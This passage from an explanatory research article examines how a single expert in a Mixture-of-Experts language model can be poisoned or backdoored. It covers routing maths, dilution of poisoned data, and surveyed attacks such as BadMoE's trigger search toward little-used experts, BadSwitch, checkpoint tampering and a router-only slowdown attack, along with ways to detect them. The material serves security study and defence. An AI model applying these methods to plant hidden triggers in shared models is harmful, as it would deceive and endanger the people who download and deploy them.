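# Poisoning a single expert in a Mixture-of-Experts model, and how to detect it

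## What is an expert in a Mixture-of-Experts model, and what does it mean to poison one?

A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) model is a neural network that contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. A small network called the router (or gate) chooses which ones. This design lets developers enlarge a language model without a matching increase in the computation needed to run it. Mixtral 8x7B, an openly downloadable model from the French company Mistral AI, has 47 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). It uses only 13 billion of them on each token (a word or a fragment of a word), as Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) report in *Mixtral of Experts*.

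Poisoning an expert means planting unwanted behaviour in its parameters, or weights. Most experts are inactive for most of the input, so a test can miss the planted behaviour if it never activates the poisoned expert. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, mostly with an attacker who has full control of the weights. They have much less evidence about attackers who can only add bad examples to the training data.

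### One token through one layer

Most language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. A Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) layer replaces the single feed-forward network with N side by side, called experts.

A token reaches the layer as a vector $x$, a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Mixtral) that encodes the token and what earlier layers have gathered about its context. The router multiplies $x$ by a learned matrix, which gives one score $h_i$ for each expert. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

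$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{h_j}}$$

Top-k routing keeps the k experts with the highest scores. Only those experts process $x$, and the layer adds up their outputs, each multiplied by its router weight. If $T$ is the set of chosen experts and $E_i(x)$ the output of expert $i$, the layer's output, in the notation of *Switch Transformers* (2021), is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

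Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2, and the router gives a token the scores 1, −1, 2 and 0. Softmax turns these into the weights 0.24, 0.03, 0.64 and 0.09. Only experts 3 and 1 run, because they have the two largest weights. The layer's output is 0.64 times expert 3's output plus 0.24 times expert 1's. If expert 3 returned the vector (1, 0) and expert 1 returned (0, 1), the layer would output (0.64, 0.24).

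The two weights add up to only 0.88 because the softmax also gives weight to the experts that weren't selected. The fully open model in *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) computes its weights this way. Mixtral applies the softmax only to the selected experts' scores, so its weights for the same token would be 0.73 and 0.27.

If someone rewrites expert 2, the layer's output for this token stays the same, because the layer never computes expert 2's output. The change affects the layer's output only for tokens where the router gives expert 2 one of the two highest scores, and its direct effect grows with expert 2's router weight.

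Every MoE layer has its own router, which selects experts separately for each token. Mixtral has 32 such layers, so a 100-token prompt involves 3,200 routing choices. It is therefore imprecise to say that a prompt "goes to" one expert.

### Shared experts and load balancing

Some models also have shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. They are one of the two main ideas in *DeepSeekMoE* (2024), the design behind a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Their purpose, according to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), is to hold common knowledge so that the other experts need not each store a copy. The layer adds their outputs to the routed sum:

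$$y = \sum_{j} S_j(x) + \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $S_j$ is a shared expert. To keep the computing cost level, a DeepSeekMoE layer with two shared experts sends each token to two fewer of the routed ones. A shared expert gives an attacker no cover from routing, since any change to it lies in the path of every token, ordinary test inputs included. Not every developer wants them. Muennighoff and colleagues found shared experts ineffective in their own trials and left them out of OLMoE.

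Training can also leave a router favouring a few experts while the rest receive little. The usual remedy is a load-balancing loss, a penalty that developers add to the quantity that training minimises:

$$L_{\text{balance}} = \alpha \, N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in a training batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the mean probability that the router gives expert $i$ over the same batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Both *Switch Transformers* and OLMoE use $\alpha = 0.01$.

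With four experts and perfectly even routing, every $f_i$ and $P_i$ is 1/4, so the sum is 1/4 and multiplying by N gives 1. If both $f_i$ and $P_i$ are instead 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 across the four experts, the result is 1.44, and if all routing goes to one expert, it is 4. The factor N keeps the value for even routing at 1 regardless of the number of experts. Training can act only through $P_i$, because $f_i$ comes from a hard choice that has no gradient, so the penalty lowers the router's probabilities for crowded experts.

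This loss is computed from averages over a batch, so an expert can take its fair share of tokens from a varied batch and still do almost nothing on one particular task. The loss also applies only during training, so someone who alters a finished model can ignore it. A deployed model typically runs with a fixed router and nothing re-imposes the balance, as Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trigger the Straggler*.

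Some developers have dropped the extra loss. *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) reports better balance and performance without it in models of 1 and 3 billion parameters. The release announcement for Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) describes allocating tokens to experts using quantiles of the router's scores.

### How many experts there are

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an example of how much the numbers have grown. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, called it by far the biggest open-weight model at its release in July 2026. Its model card lists 93 layers, all but one of them MoE layers. The last column of the table gives average expert usage, the fraction of tokens for which an expert is among the top k. This average is always k divided by N.

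| Model | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token | Shared experts | MoE layers | Average usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 25% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 16 | 12.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 92 | 1.8% |

Mixtral has 256 experts across all its layers, OLMoE has 1,024 and Kimi K3 has more than 82,000. The number of possible combinations grows even faster. *DeepSeekMoE* counts about 4.4 billion ways to pick 8 experts out of 64 in a single layer, which is too many to test one by one.

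Evidence is mixed on whether experts specialise in subjects such as medicine or law, as their name suggests. Jiang and colleagues found that Mixtral used its experts in nearly the same proportions for physics-style papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers, with slightly different proportions only for a synthetic mathematics dataset. The patterns they did find looked more like syntax. For instance, indentation in computer code always went to the same experts, particularly in the first and last layers. Muennighoff and colleagues found more specialisation in OLMoE, by both subject and vocabulary, and found that the routing settles early in training.

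### Poisoned data, triggers and backdoors

Data poisoning means altering training examples, or adding new ones, so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The poisoning rate is the share of training examples that the attacker has altered or added. An attacker may want only to make the model worse, or may want to plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger.

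Suppose a model sorts recipes into sweet and savoury. An attacker alters 100 of the 10,000 training recipes (a poisoning rate of 1%), adding the same rare two-word phrase to each and labelling them all as sweet. The model learns to tell recipes apart, but it also learns to associate the phrase with the sweet label. Testers then try it on 1,000 recipes without the phrase, half of each kind, and it gets 960 right, a clean accuracy of 96%. If an unpoisoned model would score the same, the score gives the testers no reason to suspect poisoning.

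Next the attacker adds the phrase to the 500 savoury recipes in the test set, and the model labels 490 of them sweet, an attack success rate (ASR) of 98%. The ASR excludes the sweet recipes because a model without the backdoor would label them sweet anyway. *BADMOE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule in its classification experiments. An effective backdoor scores high on both clean accuracy and ASR, so high clean accuracy alone cannot rule one out.

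The backdoor in the recipe example could be spread over any of the model's weights. A poisoned expert is one whose weights encode at least part of the planted behaviour. How useful it is to an attacker depends on whether the trigger also steers tokens to that expert. Terminology varies between papers. Wang and colleagues use "poisoned" only for training data and call such an expert "infected".

### Three ways in

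An attacker who alters training data controls only some of the examples. These might be on web pages that a developer collects, or in a public dataset for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The developer chooses the architecture and runs the training, so the attacker cannot assign an example to a particular expert.

The developer can in principle inspect everything: the data, the loss curve, the tokens each expert receives, and copies of the model saved during training. The volume makes this difficult, as OLMoE's pretraining data alone contain about 3 billion documents. People who only download a model usually see far less. Muennighoff and colleagues published their data, code and logs, but they note that other developers who release MoE weights disclose little or nothing about how they made them.

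An attacker who tampers with a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model's weights, has much more access. They download a public checkpoint, change it, and upload the result as an improved version. They can read and rewrite every expert and router, find out which experts a task leaves idle, and train chosen parts of the model on data that nobody else will see. Wang and colleagues assume this access for their BadMoE attack, which plants a backdoor using two little-used experts in one layer. They also cite earlier work that identified a likely backdoored model among the public checkpoints on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

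The attacker in their set-up poisons only 1% of the data, but also chooses which experts are trained on the data and freezes the rest. The result therefore does not show that someone who controls only 1% of a developer's data could do the same.

After uploading the checkpoint, this attacker has no special access and can only send inputs like any other user. The user who downloads it has all the weights and can log the routing on any input, but can't see the data and logs behind the tampering. If the user also has a reference checkpoint, meaning a trusted earlier copy of the model, they can compare the two weight by weight. Any comparison should include the routers, because a tampered checkpoint may contain no poisoned expert. Zhang and colleagues changed only router weights, so that a trigger concentrates work on experts that share one processor and slows down the whole service.

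An organiser invites several parties to each train a model, then builds the feed-forward layers of each model into a joint MoE as one contributed expert. A malicious contributor controls everything about its own model, including the training data, but does not control the other experts. Whether it can influence the router depends on how the organiser assembles the parts.

The organiser can test the contributed model alone before installing it, examine its weights, and check which tokens the finished MoE sends to it. The organiser may well be unable to inspect the contributor's data, since keeping data private is one reason to build a model this way. Comparing the weights with a reference checkpoint also helps less than it does against tampering, because an honest contributor changes the weights too. MoEvil attacks the safety training of such joint models through a contributed model.

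Attacks that only manipulate a clean model's routing at inference are not poisoning, because they plant nothing in the model. *MISROUTER* (Fei, He and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks of this kind that use specially built prompts.

### Two meanings of "one expert"

In the layer formula, an expert is one feed-forward network in one layer. Expert 5 in layer 10 of Mixtral and expert 5 in layer 11 are separate networks with the same number. A contributed expert, however, is a set of feed-forward networks, one in every MoE layer.

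With Mixtral's dimensions, a single feed-forward network has about 176 million parameters, or 0.4% of the model, while a contributed expert that spans all 32 layers would have about 5.6 billion, or 12%. An attack reported to need "only one poisoned expert" could therefore change either share of the model, and an auditor who searches layer by layer would face a very different task in each case.

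## Can poisoned training data corrupt one expert without moving the average loss?

An attacker who can only add documents to a developer's training data can change an expert's weights only indirectly, through ordinary training, which adjusts them to lower the average loss over billions of tokens. A small amount of poisoned text has a negligible effect on that average, but it could be a large share of the text that one seldom-used expert receives. The concern about corrupting a single expert therefore assumes that experts receive different kinds of text and that an attacker can control which expert receives the poison. Some evidence supports the first assumption for a few experts, but almost none supports the second in language models.

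### The dilution argument

The model assigns a probability to each token of training text, based on the tokens before it. The token's loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. If a poisoned token has an excess loss of 4 nats, the model gives it about 1/55 of the probability it gives a typical clean token, because $e^4 \approx 55$.

Suppose an attacker adds 1,000 such tokens to 1,000,000 clean ones. The average loss rises by

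$$\frac{1{,}000 \times 4}{1{,}001{,}000} \approx 0.004 \text{ nats}$$

An average loss of 2.5 nats would rise to 2.504. The loss normally varies by more than that between batches of training text, so nobody would notice the increase.

Now look at one expert in one layer. Let $n$ be the number of poisoned tokens, $M$ the number of clean tokens, $u$ the expert's usage on clean text and $c$ the fraction of the poisoned tokens that reach it. The poisoned share of its input is

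$$s = \frac{c\,n}{c\,n + u\,M}$$

If the router sends all the poisoned tokens to an expert that receives 0.3% of clean tokens, that expert processes 3,000 clean tokens and 1,000 poisoned ones, so a quarter of its input is poisoned. The excess loss averaged over that expert's tokens is 1 nat, 250 times the rise in the overall average.

The result depends heavily on $u$. The table compares results at the average expert usage of three real models, keeping $c = 1$ so that every poisoned token still reaches the one expert.

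| Expert usage on clean text | Clean tokens received | Poisoned share of input | Excess loss over the expert's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% (a rarely used expert) | 3,000 | 25% | 1.0 nats |
| 1.8% (average in Kimi K3) | about 18,000 | 5.3% | 0.21 nats |
| 12.5% (average in OLMoE) | 125,000 | 0.8% | 0.03 nats |
| 25% (average in Mixtral) | 250,000 | 0.4% | 0.02 nats |

Load balancing therefore weakens the argument. With 64 experts and top-8 routing, an expert that receives 0.3% of tokens has about one fortieth of its fair share, an imbalance that the load-balancing loss is meant to prevent. With perfectly even routing and eight experts per token, a layer would need nearly 2,700 experts for each to receive only 0.3% of tokens.

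Load balancing protects an expert by sending it clean tokens, but does little to spread out the poisoned ones. If 1,000 poisoned tokens join the 125,000 clean ones at an OLMoE expert, its usage rises from 12.5% to 12.6%, so a penalty computed from usage barely changes.

Setting $c = 1$ also favors the attacker. If the router assigns poisoned tokens to experts as it does any others, then $c = u$ and the poisoned share is 0.1% in every expert, as in the whole dataset. Real poison would probably fall between these extremes. A trigger that repeats the same few tokens may well go to the same experts each time, since routing depends partly on vocabulary. A long and varied passage after the trigger would be spread across many experts.

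The argument also leaves out everything else that learns from the poison. Training corrects every weight that helped to produce an output. The correction to a chosen expert's weights $W_i$ follows the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial W_i} = p_i(x)\left(\frac{\partial E_i(x)}{\partial W_i}\right)^{\top}\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial y}$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and the other symbols are those of the layer formula. An expert that the router did not choose gets no correction from the token. Every chosen expert gets one, scaled by its router weight, and shared experts get one at full strength. The attention part of each layer learns from the token too. In Mixtral, a single expert in one layer holds only 1.4% of the parameters that a token passes through.

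Training also changes the router, tending to raise an expert's probability when more of that expert's output would lower the loss. If one expert fits the poisoned data slightly better than the others, ordinary training can send it more of that data. This could concentrate the poison in one expert without any effort from the attacker, who still could not choose which expert.

### Small doses in models without experts

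Average loss is a poor way to detect poisoning in any large model, with or without experts. The best evidence comes from dense models, in which every weight processes every token. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 dense models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

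An attack counted as successful if the perplexity of the model's generated text, the exponential of the average loss on that text, rose by more than 50 after the trigger. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few.

The larger models trained on far more clean text, so the poison made up a smaller share of their data. The largest, with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens, more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents, about 420,000 tokens in total, were 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. If each poisoned token had the 4 nats of excess loss assumed above, the largest model's average loss would rise by less than 0.00001 nats.

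The same pattern held for other backdoors. Souly and colleagues resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Across poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, the ASR depended on the number of poisoned examples the model had processed. When they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests after a trigger, raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 made little difference to the ASR.

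A plausible explanation is that almost no clean document contains the trigger, so even a large amount of clean text rarely contradicts the association. Clean text can still weaken the backdoor, since Pythia's ASR fell slowly when training continued on clean data alone.

Pythia needed more poisoned examples when the attacker packed them into fewer batches, and Souly and colleagues suspect that a backdoor needs a certain number of successive weight updates. If they are right, a router that spreads the poisoned examples across experts would give each expert fewer of these updates, though the attention layers would still receive all of them.

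No one appears to have published a replication of the near-constant poisoned-sample count on an MoE language model. Souly and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning attack on GPT-3.5-turbo, but OpenAI has not disclosed that model's architecture, so it is unclear whether the result applies to MoE models.

The nearest data are the comparison runs in Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Who Speaks for the Trigger?* They applied BadNets, a standard attack that adds a fixed trigger to training examples and changes their labels, to three MoE models. The poisoning rate was 50%, far above anything a contributor of web pages could hope for. On a test that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, the results were:

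| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch Transformer | 86.25% | 51.00% | 100.00% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 94.95% | 71.72% | 82.83% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 71.72% | 48.48% | 98.89% |

The high ASRs don't by themselves show that the backdoor worked as intended, because a model that gave the attacker's label to every review would score 100% on ASR and about 50% on clean reviews. Two of the three models came close to this. These runs show that bad data can damage an MoE, but not how little poisoned data it would take to plant a backdoor without lowering accuracy on clean reviews.

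Souly and colleagues left open whether a backdoor from pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that it can. They pretrained dense models on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then trained the models on clean data to operate a command line. Their attacker could only add documents.

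The largest model, with 4 billion parameters, produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the triggered prompts. With a different kind of trigger, the rate was only 10.5%. The model did not produce the command on ordinary test prompts, and its average on general benchmarks after pretraining was 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for unpoisoned models. The attack still sometimes worked at a poisoning rate of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, close to the amount Souly and colleagues used.

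Developers also watch the loss on a held-out set of clean text. Poison can raise this loss only by making the model worse at ordinary prediction, and a simple argument suggests that the rise should be tiny. The gradient of the clean loss is zero at the weights that minimise it. If a small poisoning rate $\varepsilon$ shifts the weights from that point by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon$, the clean loss rises in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, so a poisoning rate ten times lower makes the rise a hundred times smaller.

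Real training does not follow this rule exactly. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched pairs of clean and poisoned models and compared their perplexity on the same clean text. The relative increase roughly followed

$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

with an exponent $a$ that was not a whole number and that drifted with model size and training time. They prove that a smooth loss around a well-defined minimum would generally give $a = 2$, and they trace the discrepancy to data in which rare examples carry much of the information. When $a$ is below 2, damage fades more slowly than the simple argument predicts as the dose shrinks. Halder and colleagues used higher poisoning rates than studies of backdoors do and did not measure attack success, so their curve is a weak guide to what happens with 250 documents.

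### When clean data strengthens the poison

The dilution argument is based on the assumption that a larger poisoned share has a stronger effect. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases where a smaller share had a stronger effect. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, in response to prompts that mentioned one particular username. When they trained a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German.

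They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 clean ones, which the original model had written for other users. The new copy answered in German for 72.0% of the prompts that mentioned the name and for none of the others. In another test, they held the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share that was poisoned. The rate of German answers peaked at 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and was zero when none or all of them were.

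Their explanation is that training only on poison doesn't determine which feature of the examples the model will associate with German, because every poisoned example is both a number list and a message from the named user. Clean number lists from other users aren't paired with German, so adding them makes the name the better predictor. Clean examples worked best when they matched the poison in task and format, and unrelated instruction data weakened the backdoor.

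The effect also appeared in a small image classifier. Clarke and colleagues marked 500 digits with a white patch and labelled them as sevens. The classifier then classified 9.8% of patched digits from other classes as sevens. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the rate to 60.5%.

These experiments used dense models, and nobody seems to have tested the effect within a single expert. Even so, the results make it unsafe to rank the experts' danger by the poisoned shares in the table. An expert whose input is 25% poison could learn a cleaner link to the trigger than one whose input is nearly all poison. An expert whose input is only 0.8% poison might still learn the link if enough of its clean tokens resemble the poisoned ones.

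### Do experts receive separate data?

Poison can dominate an expert's input only if that expert receives little ordinary text. Routers divide text among experts to some extent, but studies disagree about how sharply. *What Gets Activated* (2026) reports that only a minority of experts specialise strongly in a subject and that most show hardly any preference. It also reports relatively strong specialisation in Mixtral, where Jiang and colleagues had found little division by subject, so the result evidently depends on how specialisation is measured.

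The share of experts that prefer one language varies between models. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) compares each expert's average router weight on Hebrew and English text. In a Qwen base model, 56.2% of experts preferred one of the two languages, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model. The study set the threshold for a preference at a difference of 0.1 on its index, so an expert can pass it and still handle plenty of text in both languages.

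Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, describe experts as specialists in small tasks rather than broad subjects. They found experts in early layers that join word fragments and experts in late layers that enforce formatting. One expert in OLMoE's layer 4 responds to legal and patent citations. The dilution argument is most likely to hold for a narrow expert like this, provided that the poison looks like the text the expert handles.

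An expert that processes mixed text can also contain specialised neurons. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) identifies individual neurons that respond to a single domain. It then divides each domain's share of those neurons within an expert by its share across all experts. Every domain had experts with a ratio above 1 in every layer studied. Poisoning might therefore affect only a few specialised neurons in a busy expert, and the expert's overall usage would be a poor measure of how much clean text competes with the poison. This is an inference, since the study did not involve poisoning.

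All this evidence is about which experts respond to a given kind of text. For an attacker who wants to contain the damage, it also matters whether the model depends on those experts, and only for that text. Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) tested this in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* on Command A+, an open-weight Cohere model with 218 billion parameters. Each of its layers has one shared expert and 128 routed experts, 8 of which process each token.

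The researchers first recorded how much routing mass each expert received on different kinds of text. They used this to form six families of 16 experts, one family each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, computer code and general reasoning. They pre-registered the families and their predictions, fixing both before disabling any experts. They then disabled one family at a time by setting its router scores to minus infinity in every MoE layer, which forced each token to use other experts.

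A family counted as a module if disabling it met two conditions. First, the loss on its own kind of text had to rise by more than the mean rise from disabling 16 random experts, taken over about ten random draws, plus two standard deviations. Second, the loss on any comparable kind of text could rise by at most a third as much as the loss on its own. A stricter version of the rule required both conditions to hold after allowing for sampling error.

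| Family | Rise on its own text (nats) | Random-expert threshold | Largest rise on other text | Module under the strict rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) | Yes |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) | No |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) | No |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) | No |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general) | No |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | – | No |

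Only the Arabic family passed the stricter rule. Disabling it raised perplexity on Arabic text from 8.2 to 49. The looser rule also admitted Spanish and mathematics, but the count of three depends on very small differences, since Spanish passed by 0.002 and code failed by 0.009. Mathematics looked separate from general reasoning when Salomone and colleagues measured the probability of correct answers, but entangled with it when they scored the model's answers. Arabic still passed when they repeated the test on the full-precision version of the model.

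Routing in Command A+ was also fairly even. About half of the experts received 62% of the routing mass, compared with 50% under uniform routing. Experts in the other half therefore averaged about three quarters of an even share, or nearly 5% of tokens each. If 1,000 poisoned tokens all reached an expert with that average usage, they would make up about 2% of its input. A few experts may receive much less than the average.

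This entanglement makes an attack harder to hide. If the experts that handle mathematics also support general reasoning, corrupting them will probably lower scores on tests of general reasoning. Redundancy may also make the attack fail, because damage to one expert might have no visible effect if others can do its work. When Salomone and colleagues disabled up to 32 of the experts used most across all kinds of text, the score on a broad knowledge test fell by only about 11 percentage points.

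These results only partly carry over to poisoning, because a poisoned expert, unlike a removed one, still runs and can push the output in a chosen direction. The study also focused on one model, Command A+, and used Qwen3-30B-A3B only as a check. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the leading experts for two different languages overlapped far more than those for a language and a task (0.60 against 0.19, where 1 means identical sets). The gap was much smaller in Command A+ (0.49 against 0.40). Some MoEs may therefore offer an attacker much better separated targets than Command A+ does.

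### Can data alone reach a chosen expert?

The closest demonstration comes from image classifiers. A vision MoE cuts each picture into a grid of patches and treats each patch much as a language model treats a token. In some designs, the router discards some patches. V-MoE divides a picture into 576 patches and limits how many each expert can process, so the lowest-scoring half go unprocessed. In pMoE, all 16 experts run on every picture, but each receives only the quarter of the patches that score highest for it.

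If an attacker puts a trigger in a corner of the picture, the router may therefore discard that corner or send pieces of the trigger to different experts. In *BadPatches*, te Lintelo, Chan and Picek (2025) noticed that routers tend to keep patches that contain edges and foreground objects. Their attack uses a standard image-processing method to find the patches that stand out most and applies the trigger only to those. The poisoned pictures also carry the attacker's chosen label.

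The attacker needs to change some training images and their labels, but doesn't need to see the router or control the training. The attack works because the attacker can guess from the image alone which patches a router will keep. The guess doesn't have to be exact. When te Lintelo and colleagues assumed the wrong grid size for V-MoE, the attack success rate for a small square trigger was still between 88.4% and 94.0% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%.

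The most striking result is an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.4% at a poisoning rate of 0.01%, for pMoE with a trigger that blends a faint second image into the picture. The training set, CelebA, has about 200,000 photographs of faces, so 0.01% is around 20 pictures. Other combinations did much worse at that rate, as the selected results show.

| Model | Trigger | Poisoning rate | ASR, ordinary placement | ASR, patches that stand out |
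|---|---|---|---|---|
| pMoE | Blended image | 0.01% | 3.8% | 82.4% |
| pMoE | Small square | 0.01% | 8.7% | 9.8% |
| V-MoE | Blended image | 0.01% | 2.3% | 4.1% |
| V-MoE | Small square | 0.05% | 1.6% | 84.5% |
| ViMoE | Small square | 0.05% | 15.6% | 87.1% |
| E³ | Small square | 0.05% | 82.5% | 92.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 to 3.1 percentage points at the poisoning rates that gave the highest attack success rate (ASR), and pruning inactive neurons barely weakened the backdoor.

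The placement clearly helps, but the router may not be the only reason. ViMoE keeps every patch, and its gain was as large as in models that discard some. E³ discards 70% of its patches, yet the ordinary corner trigger already worked well on it. These comparisons are loose because the models were trained on different datasets, but they suggest that several small triggers placed over the main object may be easier for any image model to learn. Te Lintelo and colleagues also point to trigger fragments going to different experts, which could happen in ViMoE.

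More importantly, BadPatches makes it likely that some expert will process the trigger, but it does not choose which one. In pMoE, where the 82.4% figure comes from, all the experts always run, so there is no idle expert to hide a backdoor in. Language models such as Mixtral and OLMoE have no counterpart to a discarded patch, because the router sends every token to k experts. Te Lintelo and colleagues leave a text version of their attack to future work.

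For language models, the nearest case is Zhao and colleagues' BadSwitch attack. It begins like data poisoning, with the researchers fine-tuning MoE models on data that contains a simple trigger. They recorded the gradients at each expert and found that some experts received strong, consistent gradients from triggered examples, while gradients from clean examples fluctuated. Poisoned data alone may therefore concentrate its effect in certain experts, as we would expect from how the router is trained.

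The rest of the attack requires control of the training process. Zhao and colleagues ranked the experts by their gradients, selected the most sensitive ones in each layer and trained the model again. This time they restricted triggered examples to the selected experts, while clean examples could still use all experts. Someone who only contributes documents cannot read the gradients or impose that restriction.

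The size of the effect is also uncertain. At a 50% poisoning rate on film reviews, BadSwitch's ASR on Switch Transformer is 90.39% in the main comparison but 69.87% in a separate test of different poisoning rates. In that separate test, the ASR also falls from 87.79% at a 10% poisoning rate to 47.62% at 20%.

Steering is difficult even for an attacker who can edit the router directly. When Zhang and colleagues first trained router weights to send triggered inputs to a target set of experts, the router sent every ordinary input there too. They needed a training objective that distinguished triggered inputs from ordinary ones. An attacker who can only poison the data cannot change the objective, and can only hope that the developer's own training produces a similar distinction.

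No published experiment appears to show an attacker corrupting a chosen expert of a language model through training data alone. Such an attack is most plausible when a developer fine-tunes a public model, because the attacker can download the same model and see which experts handle a given kind of text. Routing in OLMoE settled early in pretraining, so those assignments might well persist through fine-tuning. If the developer trains a model from scratch, the experts have no specialities until training is under way, and the attacker would have to guess which expert will handle the poisoned text.

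A convincing demonstration would need the experimenter to name the target expert in advance and change only the training data. The backdoor should then disappear when the experimenter disables that expert, but survive when they disable a random one instead. Without the second test, they could easily mistake a backdoor spread across the attention layers and many experts for one confined to the target expert.

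## How does a trigger reach the poisoned expert through the router?

An attacker who has the model's weights can run text through the model, record which experts the router picks, and search for a short phrase that the router already sends to the experts they want. BadMoE works this way, without changing the router's weights. BadSwitch instead adds a rule that confines triggered inputs to chosen experts, and Load Hijack modifies the router but not the experts.

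### What the BadMoE attacker controls

BadMoE is a checkpoint-tampering attack. Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who had no influence on the model's pretraining and cannot see its original training data, so the 1% poisoning rate refers to a fine-tuning set that the attacker builds from public data.

The backdoor targets one task that the attacker chooses in advance, such as sorting news stories by topic. Users who download the tampered model run it with ordinary software, which doesn't check for the trigger or override the router. The trigger therefore has to reach the poisoned experts through the router's normal scoring.

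In the first version of their paper, from April 2025, Wang and colleagues called the targets "dormant experts" and offered a proof that a few "dominating experts" can determine an MoE's output. The revised version calls the targets "task-underutilized experts" and replaces the proof with a more modest inequality that bounds a poisoned expert's effect.

### The routing-mass bound

Let $A$ be the set of experts that the attacker has altered in one layer, and $T$ the set that the router chooses for a token. The token's routing mass on the altered experts is

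$$m(x) = \sum_{i \in A \cap T} p_i(x)$$

If the alteration changes expert $i$'s output by $\Delta_i(x)$, the layer's output changes by

$$\Delta y = \sum_{i \in A \cap T} p_i(x)\,\Delta_i(x)$$

The length of a sum of vectors is never more than the sum of their lengths. If $\Gamma(x)$ is the length of the largest $\Delta_i(x)$, it follows that

$$\lVert \Delta y \rVert \le \Gamma(x)\, m(x)$$

Suppose the attacker has altered experts 2 and 4 in a layer that runs two experts per token. For an ordinary token, the router picks experts 1 and 3. The routing mass on the altered experts is then 0, so the alterations don't affect the layer's output, however large they are.

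For a trigger token, the router selects experts 2 and 4 with weights 0.5 and 0.3, so the routing mass is 0.8. The alterations add (3, 0) to expert 2's output and (0, 4) to expert 4's. The layer's output then shifts by 0.5 × (3, 0) + 0.3 × (0, 4) = (1.5, 1.2), a vector of length about 1.92. The upper bound on this length is 4 × 0.8 = 3.2.

A high routing mass makes a large shift possible but doesn't guarantee one. If expert 4's alteration were (−4, 0) instead, the two alterations would nearly cancel and the shift would have length 0.3, although the bound would still be 3.2. A large shift doesn't guarantee the answer the attacker wants either, because later layers still have to turn it into words.

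The bound also covers only the direct effect of the altered experts in one layer. BadMoE changes the attention parts as well, and those changes can alter both the vectors that reach the layer and the router's choices.

### Choosing the experts

The attacker first runs ordinary examples of the chosen task through the model and measures each expert's usage in one layer. For $M$ tokens $x_1, \dots, x_M$, the usage of expert $i$ is

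$$u_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{t=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\left[\,i \in T(x_t)\,\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the router chose expert $i$ for that token and 0 if it didn't. If a layer with four experts and k = 2 processes ten tokens and picks the experts 7, 8, 1 and 4 times, their usages are 0.7, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.4.

The attacker starts with the two least-used experts in the layer. If the later search finds no trigger that reaches them, the attacker tries the next pair up the ranking.

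How little-used the targeted experts are depends on the model. In the attack on chat prompts, the two experts targeted in OLMoE handled 1.9% and 0.3% of ordinary tokens, against an average of 12.5% per expert. The two targeted in Mixtral handled 19.6% and 22.4%, against an average of 25%. The term "dormant" doesn't fit Mixtral, which has few idle experts because it runs two of its eight on every token.

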